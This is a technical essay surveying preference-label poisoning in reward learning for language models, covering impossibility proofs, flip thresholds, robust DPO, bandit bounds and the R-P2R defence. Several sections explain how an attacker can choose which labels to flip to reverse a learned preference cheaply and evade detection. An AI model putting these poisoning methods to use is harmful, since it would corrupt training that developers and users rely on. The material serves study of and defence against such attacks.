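Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want, or how well they pursue it, that observation alone cannot supply. Most replies accept this and look for reasonable assumptions.

Shah and colleagues simulated people with various biases moving around 14 × 14 grids, and trained a neural network to learn how those people plan. Assuming that a person plans the same way in every grid was not enough to identify the rewards, because someone who consistently minimised the opposite reward would behave identically. The researchers therefore tested two ways to distinguish these cases. In the first, they told the learner the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. In the second, they started the network as a model of a perfectly rational planner and let training adjust it.

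Each method's score was the true reward a planner could earn using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over 12 kinds of simulated person, the method with known rewards scored 90%. Two versions of the method that started from a rational planner scored 85% and 86%, but −4% and 3% without that starting point.

When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the versions without the rational starting point predicted that person's moves in new grids at least as well as the versions that inferred a useful reward. The impossibility result would lead us to expect this, because good predictions are no evidence that a learner has found the right reward.

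Some errors remained even with the assumptions. For the perfectly rational person, an exact planning model scored 98%, compared with about 87% for the neural network. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning people's biases. They tested only simulated people on simple tasks.

Irrational behaviour can make a reward easier to infer if the learner knows what kind of irrationality to expect. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing whether to pass a dangerous hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one is. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The obstacle in Armstrong and Mindermann's result is therefore that the learner doesn't know people's biases.

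The computer scientist Stuart Russell has questioned whether the result matters in practice. In *Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, Armstrong recounts Russell's objection that it would have been ridiculous to think Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he beat the computer Deep Blue in a game in 1997. Armstrong agrees, but says that this judgement depends on context. For example, he has tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and sometimes failed.

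Armstrong suggests that language models can supply the context because they have learned from text in which people describe one another's motives. When told that Kasparov made a weak move in a match for $700,000, GPT-3 answered that he wanted to win. When told that he was playing his young daughter and wanted to encourage her, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoyment. Armstrong cautions that a system must also connect words such as "flourishing" to the right things in the world and apply them sensibly in new situations.

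A reader of the post got the same answers from a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, but mostly unhelpful ones from the original model. If feedback is needed to draw out the model's knowledge of people, an attacker who controls the preference labels may also be able to distort that knowledge.

### How the three problems differ

| | Flipped preference labels | Corrupt numerical rewards | Unknown rationality |
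|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the problem | An attacker changes labels | A sensor fault, software bug, badly specified reward or interference by the learner | The learner doesn't know people's biases |
| What the learner observes | Altered choices between two outputs | A possibly false number for each state it visits | What the person really does |
| Is malice needed? | No, though an attacker can choose the most harmful changes | No | No |

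Even the proof about labels does not require malice. A software bug that swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" columns of a dataset would produce the same data as an attacker who flipped every label. Unlike a bug, though, an attacker can look for the worst case.

Even if nobody could tamper with the labels, the problem of unknown rationality would remain. A verified label proves that a person preferred A to B, but not that A is better for them. To infer the true reward from verified labels, a learner still needs an assumption about how people choose, such as the Bradley–Terry model.

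## What the argument assumes, and the objections to each premise

The impossibility proofs rest on five premises:

1. The preference labels are the learner's only evidence about the true reward.
2. No single policy is near-optimal for every reward that people might have.
3. The learner does not know how the attacker changed the labels.
4. An algorithm has to do well in the worst case, not just on average.
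5. The true reward decides whether it has done well, not the labels it received.

Each of them can fail, and a learner may then do well even though an attacker controls every label.

### Evidence that does not come from the labels

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people like before anyone collects a preference label. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model can use this knowledge to label comparisons itself. The model starts from a few random labels and searches for a labelling in which it can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. On pairs of chatbot replies, a Llama model trained on these labels agreed with the majority of four human judges 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for one trained on ordinary human labels.

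Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained on production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Another production reward model assigned the scores, so they measure agreement with an existing automatic judge, not directly with people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a reward model built without human labels made correct moral judgements 71.3–75.4% of the time, close to the human-supervised version.

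An attacker who controls the human labels cannot affect a system that doesn't use them, so the premise as stated is false for language models. The proof needs only a weaker premise, because the coin-toss attack works just as well on the true rewards that are still possible given the learner's other evidence.

The labels matter most for things the model could not have known. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and their method predicted this person's choices no better than chance. A company's house style or one user's taste may be just as hard to predict.

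Some models even improve when trained on random rewards, which looks like a more serious problem for the proof. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of the language model OLMo-2 on rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. One version started at 13.5% accuracy, and the best of its 16 runs ended at 80.0%. An earlier version, trained on the same responses with the same rewards, never finished above 9.5%.

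In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens (fragments of text). Accuracy still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% without it. They conclude that the gains depend on the starting model and the prompt, and they prove that the rewards carry no information about correctness.

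*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that some models had already seen the test questions. Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard maths benchmark but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. Contamination can't fully explain the gains, because Mao and colleagues also saw gains on newly generated problems.

None of this contradicts the proof, because a developer can toss the coins without collecting any labels and get the same gains. The best runs also make the method look more effective than it usually is. The version that once reached 80.0% gained only 4.5 points on average in that experiment, and a developer would need correct answers to know which of the 16 runs to keep.

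### Policies that are good whatever people want

Suppose an assistant can give answer A, B or C. Everyone knows that A is best, but the developer doesn't know whether people prefer B to C. The true rewards might be (1, 0.6, 0) or (1, 0, 0.6). An attacker who writes every label can hide which is correct, so the learner cannot recover the reward. But the learner can still give answer A every time, with zero regret.

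A policy can do well without labels even if the possible rewards disagree about the best answer. For example, B and C might each answer one reading of an ambiguous question, while A asks the student which one they meant. If the rewards for A, B and C are either (0.9, 1, 0) or (0.9, 0, 1), A is always 0.1 worse than the best answer. If the developer can accept the lowest worst-case regret that a policy can achieve without labels, the impossibility result doesn't rule out an acceptable policy.

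Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found robot-control tasks that behave somewhat like this. They trained offline algorithms, which learn from recorded behaviour, after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On a task where a simulated robot must hop forward without falling over, the resulting policies often did much better than the recorded behaviour, and some beat policies trained on the true rewards.

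Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions that could take them outside the recorded data. That data usually comes from fairly sensible behaviour. If every policy that stays within the data is near-optimal, a pessimistic algorithm will learn a near-optimal policy from any reward. In a small grid example, Li and colleagues ended a recording whenever the agent touched lava, but let an agent that reached the goal stay there. The longest recordings were therefore the successful ones, and a pessimistic learner headed for the goal under all three false rewards.

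Reversing the rewards failed here because the recorded behaviour stayed intact and was itself evidence of what people wanted. Li and colleagues warn that recordings can also be biased *against* what a user wants, in which case even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a loosely similar effect. A large penalty limits the damage from false labels but also how much the system can learn from honest ones.

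Knowing the form of the reward can make some attacks harder. Wang (2025), in *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives exact conditions under which attackers can succeed against learners in linear problems, and finds some of these problems intrinsically robust. An attacker with no limit can still succeed by replacing every label with a coin toss, since a reward of zero everywhere is also linear and makes every pair a tie.

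### When the learner knows the attacker's rule

A learner that knows every label is false can flip them all back and recover the genuine data. The amount of change is therefore not the obstacle to learning the true reward, although Yang, Lyu and colleagues attribute the impossibility to unlimited changes.

A formula in Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, makes this easy to see. They adapt DPO to labels that flip at random with a known probability ε. Let L be the usual loss on a recorded label, and L_rev the loss with that label reversed. Their corrected loss is

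[(1 − ε) L − ε L_rev] / (1 − 2ε),

which on average equals the loss on the genuine label. The paper assumes that ε is below 1/2, but the algebra works for any other value except 1/2 itself. At ε = 1 the formula reduces to L_rev, so the learner flips every label back. At ε = 1/2 the denominator is zero, and no correction exists.

When labels are flipped at a known rate ε, the error bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), so the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of that factor. A rate of 45% requires about 100 times as many labels as clean data. A rate of 90% requires only about 1.6 times as many, because flipping every label leaves only 10% of them wrong.

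Automatic checkers of maths answers and computer code show the same pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such checkers and uses a quantity J, which is 1 minus the rate of accepting wrong answers minus the rate of rejecting right ones. If the errors are random, then in theory the learner improves when J is positive, makes no progress when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. Experiments on code generation agree. A learner that knew J was negative could reverse the rewards and keep learning.

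The theory is only approximate. In one of the surveyed experiments, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a maths benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

Knowing how many labels the attacker flipped is much less useful than knowing the rule it followed. Suppose the learner receives 27 labels for A and 73 for B, and knows that exactly 46 of the 100 are false. People may have given A 73 labels, 46 of which the attacker flipped. Or they may have given A 27 labels, and the attacker flipped 23 labels in each direction, leaving the totals unchanged. So the learner can't tell which answer people prefer, even though it knows how many labels are false.

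A learner can, however, have a useful guarantee without knowing the attacker's budget. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), the learner receives numerical rewards and isn't told their total corruption C. Di and colleagues list the paper's regret bound as roughly √(KT) + KC, for K actions and T rounds. The bound grows with C, and when C is close to T it exceeds the largest possible regret and so guarantees nothing.

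### Averages instead of worst cases

Most datasets probably do not come from an all-powerful attacker, so a developer might prefer to judge an algorithm by its average regret. This requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each combination of true reward and attack.

Suppose the received labels favour B, and the only possibilities are the honest world, where people prefer B, and the flipped world, where they prefer A. If the honest world has probability q, choosing B has an expected regret of 1 − q. If the prior is right and q = 0.99, the expected regret is 0.01, far below the worst-case figure of 1/2.

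But small changes to the prior can reverse the decision. Suppose a model's earlier training makes it 95% confident that people prefer A, and then 73 of 100 labels favour B. Either people prefer B and the labels are honest, or people prefer A and an attacker flipped every label. If the probability of an attack is 2% regardless of what people prefer, the two explanations have weights of 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 and 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. The learner should choose B, with 72% confidence. If the probability of an attack is 10%, the weights become 0.045 and 0.095, and the learner should choose A, with 68% confidence. The decision changes at 5%, where an attack is as likely as the model initially thought it was that people prefer B.

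That probability has to come from outside the labels, perhaps from security audits, records of past tampering or verified labels. Past frequencies are a reasonable guide to software bugs, but attackers can respond to the developer's beliefs, and they gain more by changing labels the developer trusts. Bayesian reasoning also doesn't protect a learner in the worst case, as Everitt and colleagues showed with a careful learner that suffered near-total losses.

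A developer could also use a prior over the true reward and assume nothing about the attacker. If exactly one of ten answers is good, and answer 1 is the good one with probability 0.6, always choosing answer 1 has an expected regret of 0.4. Under the coin-toss attack, no algorithm can do better, because the labels add no information to the prior.

If the honest and flipped worlds are equally likely, every learner has an average regret of 1/2. A developer who has no idea which world is real therefore faces the same loss on average as in the worst-case proof.

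### Algorithms that succeed on arbitrary feedback

Some algorithms learn successfully from feedback that an opponent chooses freely, which seems to contradict the impossibility result. In the adversarial bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees a reward that may follow no pattern, yet it can keep its regret over T rounds from growing much faster than √T.

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, proved a similar result for comparisons. An opponent fixes in advance the probability that each item beats each other item in every round. Each round, the learner picks two items and receives one label. An item's Borda score is its average probability of beating the others in that round. Regret measures how far the learner's two items fall short of the item with the highest total score.

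The algorithm keeps a weight for each item, picks both items to compare at random according to the weights, and raises the weights of items that seem to have high Borda scores. It always gives every item some chance of being picked. For K items and T rounds, its expected regret is at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), whatever probabilities the opponent chose. With two items and a million rounds, this bound is about 67,000, or less than 0.07 per round.

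If an attacker flips every label while this algorithm compares answers A and B, A beats B in 27% of the received labels, so A's Borda score is 0.27 and B's is 0.73. The algorithm learns to choose B, and its average Borda regret shrinks towards zero. Under the true reward, however, comparing B with itself gives a regret of 2 in every round, which is the maximum.

The same run succeeds by one measure and fails completely by the other. Borda scores are computed from the same probabilities that generate the labels, so whichever answer the attacker makes the labels favour is right by definition. That definition suits the problem Saha and colleagues had in mind. Their examples include film recommendations, where people's tastes change with the day and the hour. A changed label there reflects a changed preference, but a label flipped by an attacker does not reflect anyone's preference.

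For numerical rewards there is a simple way to convert one measure into the other. If an attacker changes each reward in a round by at most some amount, the gap between any two actions changes by at most twice that amount. Adding up the rounds gives

true regret ≤ observed regret + 2C,

where C is the sum of the largest changes in each round. *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) contains a proof that, in a case with two actions, expected true regret equals observed regret plus expected corruption, up to constant factors. With no limit on corruption, the extra term can be as large as the whole run. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) notes that the corrupted problem then becomes the ordinary adversarial one, and counts regret on the losses *after* corruption.

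### Detecting the attack

A developer who noticed an attack could discard the labels, but reversing every label leaves little to notice. If people rank three answers A, B, C, the reversed labels rank them C, B, A, which is equally consistent and fits the Bradley–Terry model equally well.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues designed their attack to preserve this fit. The fixed baseline in their comparisons should win against itself half the time, so they require the baseline's true reward to be zero unless the target policy could produce the baseline. Otherwise, the attacker's rule would make the baseline lose to itself more than half the time, which is impossible under any Bradley–Terry reward.

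A developer using common sense will notice a clumsy reversal, such as labels that show people preferring gibberish to English. But an attacker can leave those pairs alone and reverse only the pairs on which the developer has no firm opinion and therefore needed labels.

Partial attacks are easier to detect. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a method that estimates the probability that each label has been flipped. In its experiments, the estimates clearly separated flipped labels from genuine ones. However, separating them requires data that contains both kinds and a reason to believe that a particular group is the genuine one. The defence by Yang, Xu and Lai avoids this difficulty because it does not try to identify the flipped labels. Its guarantee relies on a known limit on their number.

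Labels replaced with coin tosses are easy to notice, but noticing them does not recover the lost preferences. With 100 labels on each of several dozen pairs, honest data would normally show some clear favourites. If every pair comes out near 50 to 50, either people are indifferent between the options in every pair or someone has replaced the labels. A developer who tracks only test accuracy could still miss the damage. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which randomly flips labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, one version's test accuracy rose slightly as the noise increased.

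### Whether the result is trivial

It may seem obvious that nobody can learn from data that an enemy has written, and the conclusion is easy to prove once the premises are stated. Everitt and colleagues compare their version to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no optimisation method is best on every problem.

The argument still shows that no defence can be robust to *every* attack on the labels, whatever loss function it uses. If a paper seems to offer such a defence, it must have dropped at least one of the premises by limiting the corruption, using other evidence, or measuring success in a way that lets the attacker define the right answer.

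The impossibility also means that some terms in published guarantees can't be eliminated. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound becomes infinite at a flip rate of one half, and Di and colleagues' regret bound includes a term proportional to C. Better analysis might improve the constants, but it can't produce a bound that stays small no matter how many labels the attacker changes.

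The argument requires little corruption. The attacker only has to make two possible worlds look alike, which it can do by changing labels until the two answers appear tied in both. An attacker who sees the genuine labels must change about 23 in 100 to create a tie when the reward gap is 1, but only about 5 in 100 when the gap is 0.2. With the smaller gap, the learner still can't tell which answer people prefer, and its regret is at least 0.1 in one of the two worlds. This loss is smaller than it would be with a gap of 1, but a rule that keeps 95% of the labels genuine would not prevent it.

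## Limiting the flips on each comparison

A limit on flips protects the order of two answers only if people prefer one strongly enough. The exact limit is easiest to derive for a single pair with enough labels that ordinary human inconsistency averages out. The attacker sees the genuine labels and can flip at most a fraction η of them.

### When the better answer can still be identified

Suppose A is better than B by Δ, so a share σ(Δ) of the genuine labels favours A. The attacker does the most damage by flipping only labels that favour A, which lowers A's share to σ(Δ) − η. If η is below σ(Δ) − 1/2, A keeps its majority, and a learner that follows the majority chooses correctly.

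If η is equal to σ(Δ) − 1/2 or larger, the attacker can bring A's share down to exactly one half. It can do the same to B's share in the opposite world, where B is better by Δ. The learner then receives the same labels in both worlds. So the order survives exactly when

η < σ(|Δ|) − 1/2.

| Reward gap | Genuine labels for the better answer | Flips that can hide the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 5.0% |
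| 0.5 | 62.2% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 49.3% |

An honest majority of labels is not enough, because people disagree with themselves and each other. Some genuine labels therefore favour the worse answer, and the attacker only has to overcome the remaining margin in favour of the better one. If people never made mistakes, every genuine label would favour the better answer, and an honest majority would be enough.

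A limit on η still restores a useful guarantee, because the attacker can hide only small gaps. Solving the threshold for the gap shows that the majority can be wrong only when

|Δ| ≤ log[(1/2 + η)/(1/2 − η)].

A learner that follows the majority therefore has a regret of at most 0.04 when η is 1%, 0.20 when η is 5% and 0.41 when η is 10%. No rule can guarantee a regret below half of these amounts, because the attacker can produce a tie in two worlds whose regrets add up to the full gap.

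The number of labels the learner needs grows roughly as 1/(σ(|Δ|) − 1/2 − η)² as η approaches the threshold. For a gap of 1, an attacker that can flip 20% of the labels reduces A's lead over one half from 23.1 percentage points to 3.1, so the learner needs about 55 times as many labels as without an attack.

A learner can also choose the right answer without being able to confirm that it is right. If the gap is 1 and η is 15%, the attacker can lower A's share to 58%, so the majority still favours A. But a learner that knows only the 15% limit has to allow for a genuine share anywhere between 43% and 73%, and at 43% B would be better by about 0.28. To rule out that B is better, the learner needs A's received share to exceed one half by more than η. The attacker can prevent that whenever η is at least half of σ(Δ) − 1/2, which is about 11.6% for a gap of 1.

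The threshold also falls by about half if the learner compares A and B only with a baseline whose reward lies midway between theirs, and never with each other. If A has a reward of 1, B has 0 and the baseline has 0.5, A beats the baseline in 62.2% of genuine labels and B beats it in 37.8%. The attacker can move both shares to 50% by flipping 12.2% of the labels on each comparison, compared with 23.1% for a direct comparison of A and B.

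### What more labels cannot settle

Suppose A wins 70% of the received labels and the attacker may have flipped up to 5% of them. A's genuine share lies between 65% and 75%, so the reward gap lies between log(65/35) ≈ 0.62 and log(75/25) ≈ 1.10. A million more labels would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but they would not narrow this interval, because the attacker can flip 5% of them too.

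In *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, Horowitz and Manski (1992) prove a general version of this result. If an outcome has an observed frequency Q and at most a share λ of the data are wrong, the true frequency lies between Q − λ and Q + λ, within the limits of 0 and 1. Any value in that range could be the true one, so no estimator can narrow it. They recommend estimating the range instead of a single number.

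Q always lies inside the range, so a learner that knows only an upper limit on flips cannot show from the labels on one pair that any were flipped.

The interval widens as η rises. At 20%, A's genuine share could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, so the learner can no longer determine that A is better. At 30%, the share could be as high as 100%, which would make the gap infinite.

An interval from 0.62 to 1.10 is enough to choose between A and B, since A is better at every value in it. It may not be enough when an assistant has to trade one request against another. Suppose a change to its policy would replace B with A on one request but lose 0.8 of true reward on another, equally common one. Because 0.8 lies inside the interval, the learner can't determine whether the change is an improvement, however many labels it collects on A and B.

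*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) studies how this kind of uncertainty affects a search among many options. The learner wants the option with the highest median reward, but each sample has a probability ε of coming from an arbitrary distribution. Even infinite data leave some uncertainty about each option's median. The effective gap between two options is the difference between their medians minus the uncertainty in both. If the effective gap is positive, the number of samples needed grows roughly as its inverse square, but if it is zero or negative, no number of samples is enough.

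Successive elimination, a standard method, needs little change to handle contaminated samples. It samples all the remaining options and drops any that falls clearly behind the leader. Several faster methods fail because they rely on being able to discard the best option as long as a nearly equal one remains. The total loss from these replacements stays small when the samples are clean, but with contamination each replacement can add an error that more data won't remove.

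### Random flips do much less damage

If a faulty system randomly flips a fraction q of the labels, A's genuine share p becomes q + (1 − 2q)p, which is the earlier formula for blind flips rearranged. The preference order therefore stays the same for any q below 1/2. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage with the same number of flips. With a reward gap of 1, flipping 23.1% of the labels at random leaves A with 62%, because some flips help A and partly cancel those that hurt it. Flipping the same number of labels, but only ones that favor A, leaves it with 50%.

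Random flips and the attack also have very different effects on a trained policy. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the randomly flipped labels gives a gap of 0.51 instead of 1. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, training with this smaller gap still makes it give answer A more than 99% of the time. After the attack, the fitted gap is zero, so the policy gives each answer half the time.

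Between these two cases is an attacker that must pick which labels to overwrite before seeing them, but can then write whatever it likes. Horowitz and Manski call this contaminated sampling, and derive a narrower range for the true frequency, from (Q − λ)/(1 − λ) to Q/(1 − λ). Applying each rule to the same pair gives:

| Source of the changes | Possible gaps if A wins 70% and the limit is 5% | Limit at which a gap of 1 can look like a tie |
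|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees the genuine labels | 0.62 to 1.10 | 23.1% |
| Attacker picks labels blindly, then overwrites them | 0.77 to 1.03 | 31.6% |
| Random flips at an unknown rate up to the limit | 0.85 to 0.96 | 50% |

The blind attacker has to overwrite 31.6% of the labels to create a tie. About 27% of those already favoured B, so it changes 23.1% of all labels, the same share as the attacker that can see the labels.

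If the learner knows q exactly, the interval shrinks to a point as labels accumulate. The learner can sometimes infer q from inconsistencies between comparisons. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a fault flips 10% of labels at random. The better answer then gets 68.5% of the labels in each neighbouring pair, and 80.5% when the best answer is compared with the worst. If the learner ignores the flips, these shares imply reward gaps of 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42. The first two gaps should add up to the third, but they add up to 1.55.

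Correcting for a flip rate of either 10% or 90% makes the gaps add up, and no other rate does. Correcting for 90% reverses every preference. The learner therefore needs to know only that q is below one half, provided that all pairs share the same rate and people follow the Bradley–Terry model. Angluin and Laird's *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1987) similarly showed that a learner classifying examples can estimate the rate of random labelling errors knowing only that it is below one half.

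An attacker doesn't flip labels at a fixed rate that a learner could estimate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the same difference between random and adversarial errors in classification theory. Many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy despite random errors at a fixed rate below one half. But when an adversary chooses the errors, every algorithm has a minimum error rate that depends on the share of examples the adversary controls.

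Random faults can also affect some comparisons more than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* adjusts each label's training signal according to the estimated probability that the label was flipped. If that probability is one half, the label gets no weight. Above one half, the method trains the model towards the opposite preference, but only while the model is uncertain about the pair. The adjustment is only as good as the estimates, and an attacker can choose flips that a method for estimating random errors is not designed to detect.

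### An experiment with swapped labels

The random-swap experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* shows these effects in real reward models. It used 160,800 training pairs and tested each model on 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels.

Swapping 10% of the labels reduced DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, swapping 20% reduced it by 2.5 points, and swapping 30% by 4.5 points. Swapping 50% reduced it by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing. This is roughly what the formula for random flips predicts, since the flips don't change which response in each pair is favored on average until q reaches one half.

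The formula also predicts that random flips halve a small reward gap at q = 25%, and a larger gap at a lower q. DeBERTa's halving point of 16% fits this, but Gemma's 33% is higher than the formula predicts for any gap. Gemma's scores may not have reached the best fit to the labels, because the experiment trained each model for only one pass through the data.

A second test also swapped 30% of the labels, but chose them by the size of the score gap between the two replies. DeBERTa disagreed with the clean model on 23% of test pairs when the swapped pairs had the largest gaps, and on 40% when they had the smallest. Swapping half of all labels at random resulted in 44% disagreement. The thresholds for a single pair don't fully explain the difference, because a reward model also applies what it learns from one pair to others. But the result shows that the overall share of flipped labels is a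 poor measure of the damage.

The damage also affected which replies the reward models chose. For each of 200 requests, a language model wrote 64 candidates, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The clean reward model then scored the selected replies. By that measure, the model trained with 50% swaps did no better than random selection, even though the scores it gave its own choices kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

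The paper suggests that many people would not notice a flip if a developer showed them their recorded choices and asked them to confirm. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and explained some of their choices. On four of the comparisons, the page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected. Workers noticed in only 9% of the 200 cases. In the other cases, some of their explanations praised details found only in the rejected reply. Professional labelling tools often show the two replies side by side, which this page did not, so labellers using those tools may notice more flips.

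### Repeating each comparison many times

Yang, Lyu and colleagues designed Robust Preference-to-Reward (R-P2R) to defend against an attacker that can flip at most c of the m labels on any one comparison. R-P2R modifies the Preference-to-Reward interface that they attacked in two ways. It collects enough labels on each comparison to outweigh c flips, and it raises every trajectory's share of wins before turning that share into a reward estimate.

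If a trajectory beats the baseline in a share ō of the received labels, R-P2R replaces ō with

ō + γ(1 − ō), where γ = c/(c + m).

The correction is meant to encourage the learner to keep exploring trajectories that an attacker may have made look bad. Suppose a trajectory wins 73 of 100 comparisons before the attacker flips five of the wins to losses. The received share is 68%, γ is 5/105, and the corrected share is about 69.5%, so the correction recovers about 1.5 of the five lost percentage points. Without an attack, it would have raised the share from 73% to about 74.3%. If the attacker had instead flipped five losses to wins, it would have slightly increased the overestimate.

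Yang, Lyu and colleagues point out that the correction also preserves the order of the shares. It therefore can't undo a reversal. If an attacker has made a good trajectory win less often than a bad one, the good one still ranks lower afterward.

Their Theorem V.1 says how many labels the learner should collect on each comparison:

m = max{ 256 d ln(4d/δ) / (ε₀²α²), 32c√d / (αε₀) }.

Here d (the Eluder dimension) and α mean the same as in the bound on the attack's cost, and ε₀ is half the reward error that the underlying reinforcement learning method can tolerate. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner then finds a policy within ε of the best under the true reward. The first term is large enough to average out human inconsistency, and the second to dilute the flips.

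When the second term is the larger one, rearranging it gives the share of flips that the theorem tolerates:

c/m = αε₀ / (32√d).

The grid simulation uses d = 605, α = 0.196 and ε₀ = 0.0025, so this share is about six labels in every ten million. By comparison, hiding which of two answers is better takes 5% of the labels even when the gap between them is only 0.2.

Part of the difference arises because the theorem requires accurate reward estimates. Errors on up to d trajectories can add up, so the proof requires each estimate to be within ε₀/(4√d) of the truth. In the simulation, that tolerance is about 0.000025, while the two best actions differ in reward by 0.1. The theorem also gives a sufficient number of labels, so fewer might be enough.

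The protection against flipped labels comes from repeating the comparison, not from the correction γ. In the proof, γ only adds a further error of at most c/m. Without it, the same argument would need only half as many labels in the second term.

### What the simulation tested

Yang, Lyu and colleagues tested R-P2R on the same grid as before, with an attacker that flipped c wins into losses for every action except down. The learner chose the best action 97.72% of the time (24,429,701 out of 25 million), as did the original algorithm without an attack (24,429,805 out of 25 million).

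The defence succeeded, but the attack was very weak. The paper chooses c and m by a formula that makes the two terms in the theorem equal. With its values for the other parameters and δ = 0.01, this gives about five million flips among eight trillion labels per comparison. Only a simulated person could provide that many labels. If the learner had to make all 605 possible comparisons, it would need nearly five quadrillion labels.

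Flipping five million of eight trillion labels changes a win share by less than one part in a million. The attacker would have to lower the win share of "right", the best action, from 64.6% to 62.2% to make it look no better than "up", the second best. That would take about 37,000 times as many flips as the test allowed. The undefended algorithm would almost certainly have withstood this attack too, but Yang, Lyu and colleagues do not report running it under the same limit. The 97.72% result is therefore consistent with the theorem but is not evidence that the correction helps.

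### A fixed number of flips and a fixed share

R-P2R can give a guarantee because c stays fixed while the learner chooses m. If the gap is 1 and the attacker can flip only five labels on a pair, the flips can lower A's share from 73% to 68% when m is 100, but by only 0.05 percentage points when m is 10,000. As m grows, the corrupted share c/m tends to zero, so the learner can recover the reward gap to any desired accuracy. A limit that grew more slowly than m, such as √m, would have the same effect.

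To identify the better answer, the learner needs the number of labels m to exceed c/(σ(|Δ|) − 1/2), plus some extra labels to allow for human inconsistency. If the attacker can flip c = 50 labels, the minimum is about 216 labels for a reward gap of 1 and about 1,000 for a gap of 0.2. With 400 labels and a gap of 1, the chance that the attacker can overturn the majority is at most about 1 in 8,000.

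The learner's estimate improves in this way even if c is unknown, because the majority eventually favours the better answer as long as c is fixed. But without a known upper limit on c, there is no way to tell when the learner has collected enough labels.

The guarantee fails if the attacker can flip a share of the extra labels too. Setting c = ηm in the second term of the theorem gives

m ≥ 32ηm√d / (αε₀).

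The m on each side cancels, leaving a condition on η alone. If η is above αε₀/(32√d), no value of m satisfies the theorem's condition. A better proof might allow a larger share of flips, but there would still be an interval of possible gaps, and the order of two answers still could not be recovered once η reaches σ(|Δ|) − 1/2.

Whether the attacker is limited to a fixed number of flips or to a share of the labels depends on how they get access. If a website accepts one vote per account on each pair and the attacker has 50 accounts, c is 50 however many other people vote. If the attacker controls 5% of a workforce and the developer assigns comparisons at random, collecting more labels also brings in more of the attacker's. Yang, Lyu and colleagues justify their limit by saying that intercepting and changing labels is costly, so an attacker may manage only "a small portion" of them. That is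 a share, but their theorem requires a fixed number, or a share smaller than most attackers would need.

Repetition also requires the learner to ask the same question many times. *Aligning to Illusions* says that people usually treat one label per pair as enough. With only one label per pair (m = 1), an attacker who can flip one label on every pair can flip the whole dataset. In that case, a useful limit has to cover many pairs at once, either across a fixed dataset, as in the defence by Yang, Xu and Lai, or over a whole online run.

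## Limiting the share of flipped labels in a fixed dataset

In a fixed dataset, where most pairs may have only one label, researchers limit the share η of flipped labels across the whole dataset. The attacker can still choose which labels to flip, so even a small share may be enough to reverse all the labels that bear on one question.

### Why a small share can do great damage

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 comparisons. In 9,900 of them the two answers differ only in politeness, and in the other 100 they differ only in whether they cite a source. Citing a source raises the true reward by 1, so 73 of those 100 labels favour the answer that cites one. Flipping 23 of the 73 would produce a tie, but an attacker flips 46, which leaves 27. A learner that fits one weight for politeness and one for sources then estimates that citing a source lowers the reward by 1. It leaves sources out of every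 answer and loses 1 unit of true reward on every request, although the attacker changed only 0.46% of the labels.

If a faulty system had flipped 46 of the 10,000 labels at random, on average fewer than one would have fallen among the 100 that matter.

The loss is large because the learner relies on 1% of its data for a choice it makes on every request. If those 100 labels had concerned only one request in a hundred, reversing them would have caused an average loss of 0.01 per request. *Coverage* is the extent to which a dataset contains the comparisons relevant to good policies. It matters even when every label is genuine. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the accuracy of any purely offline method depends on coverage.

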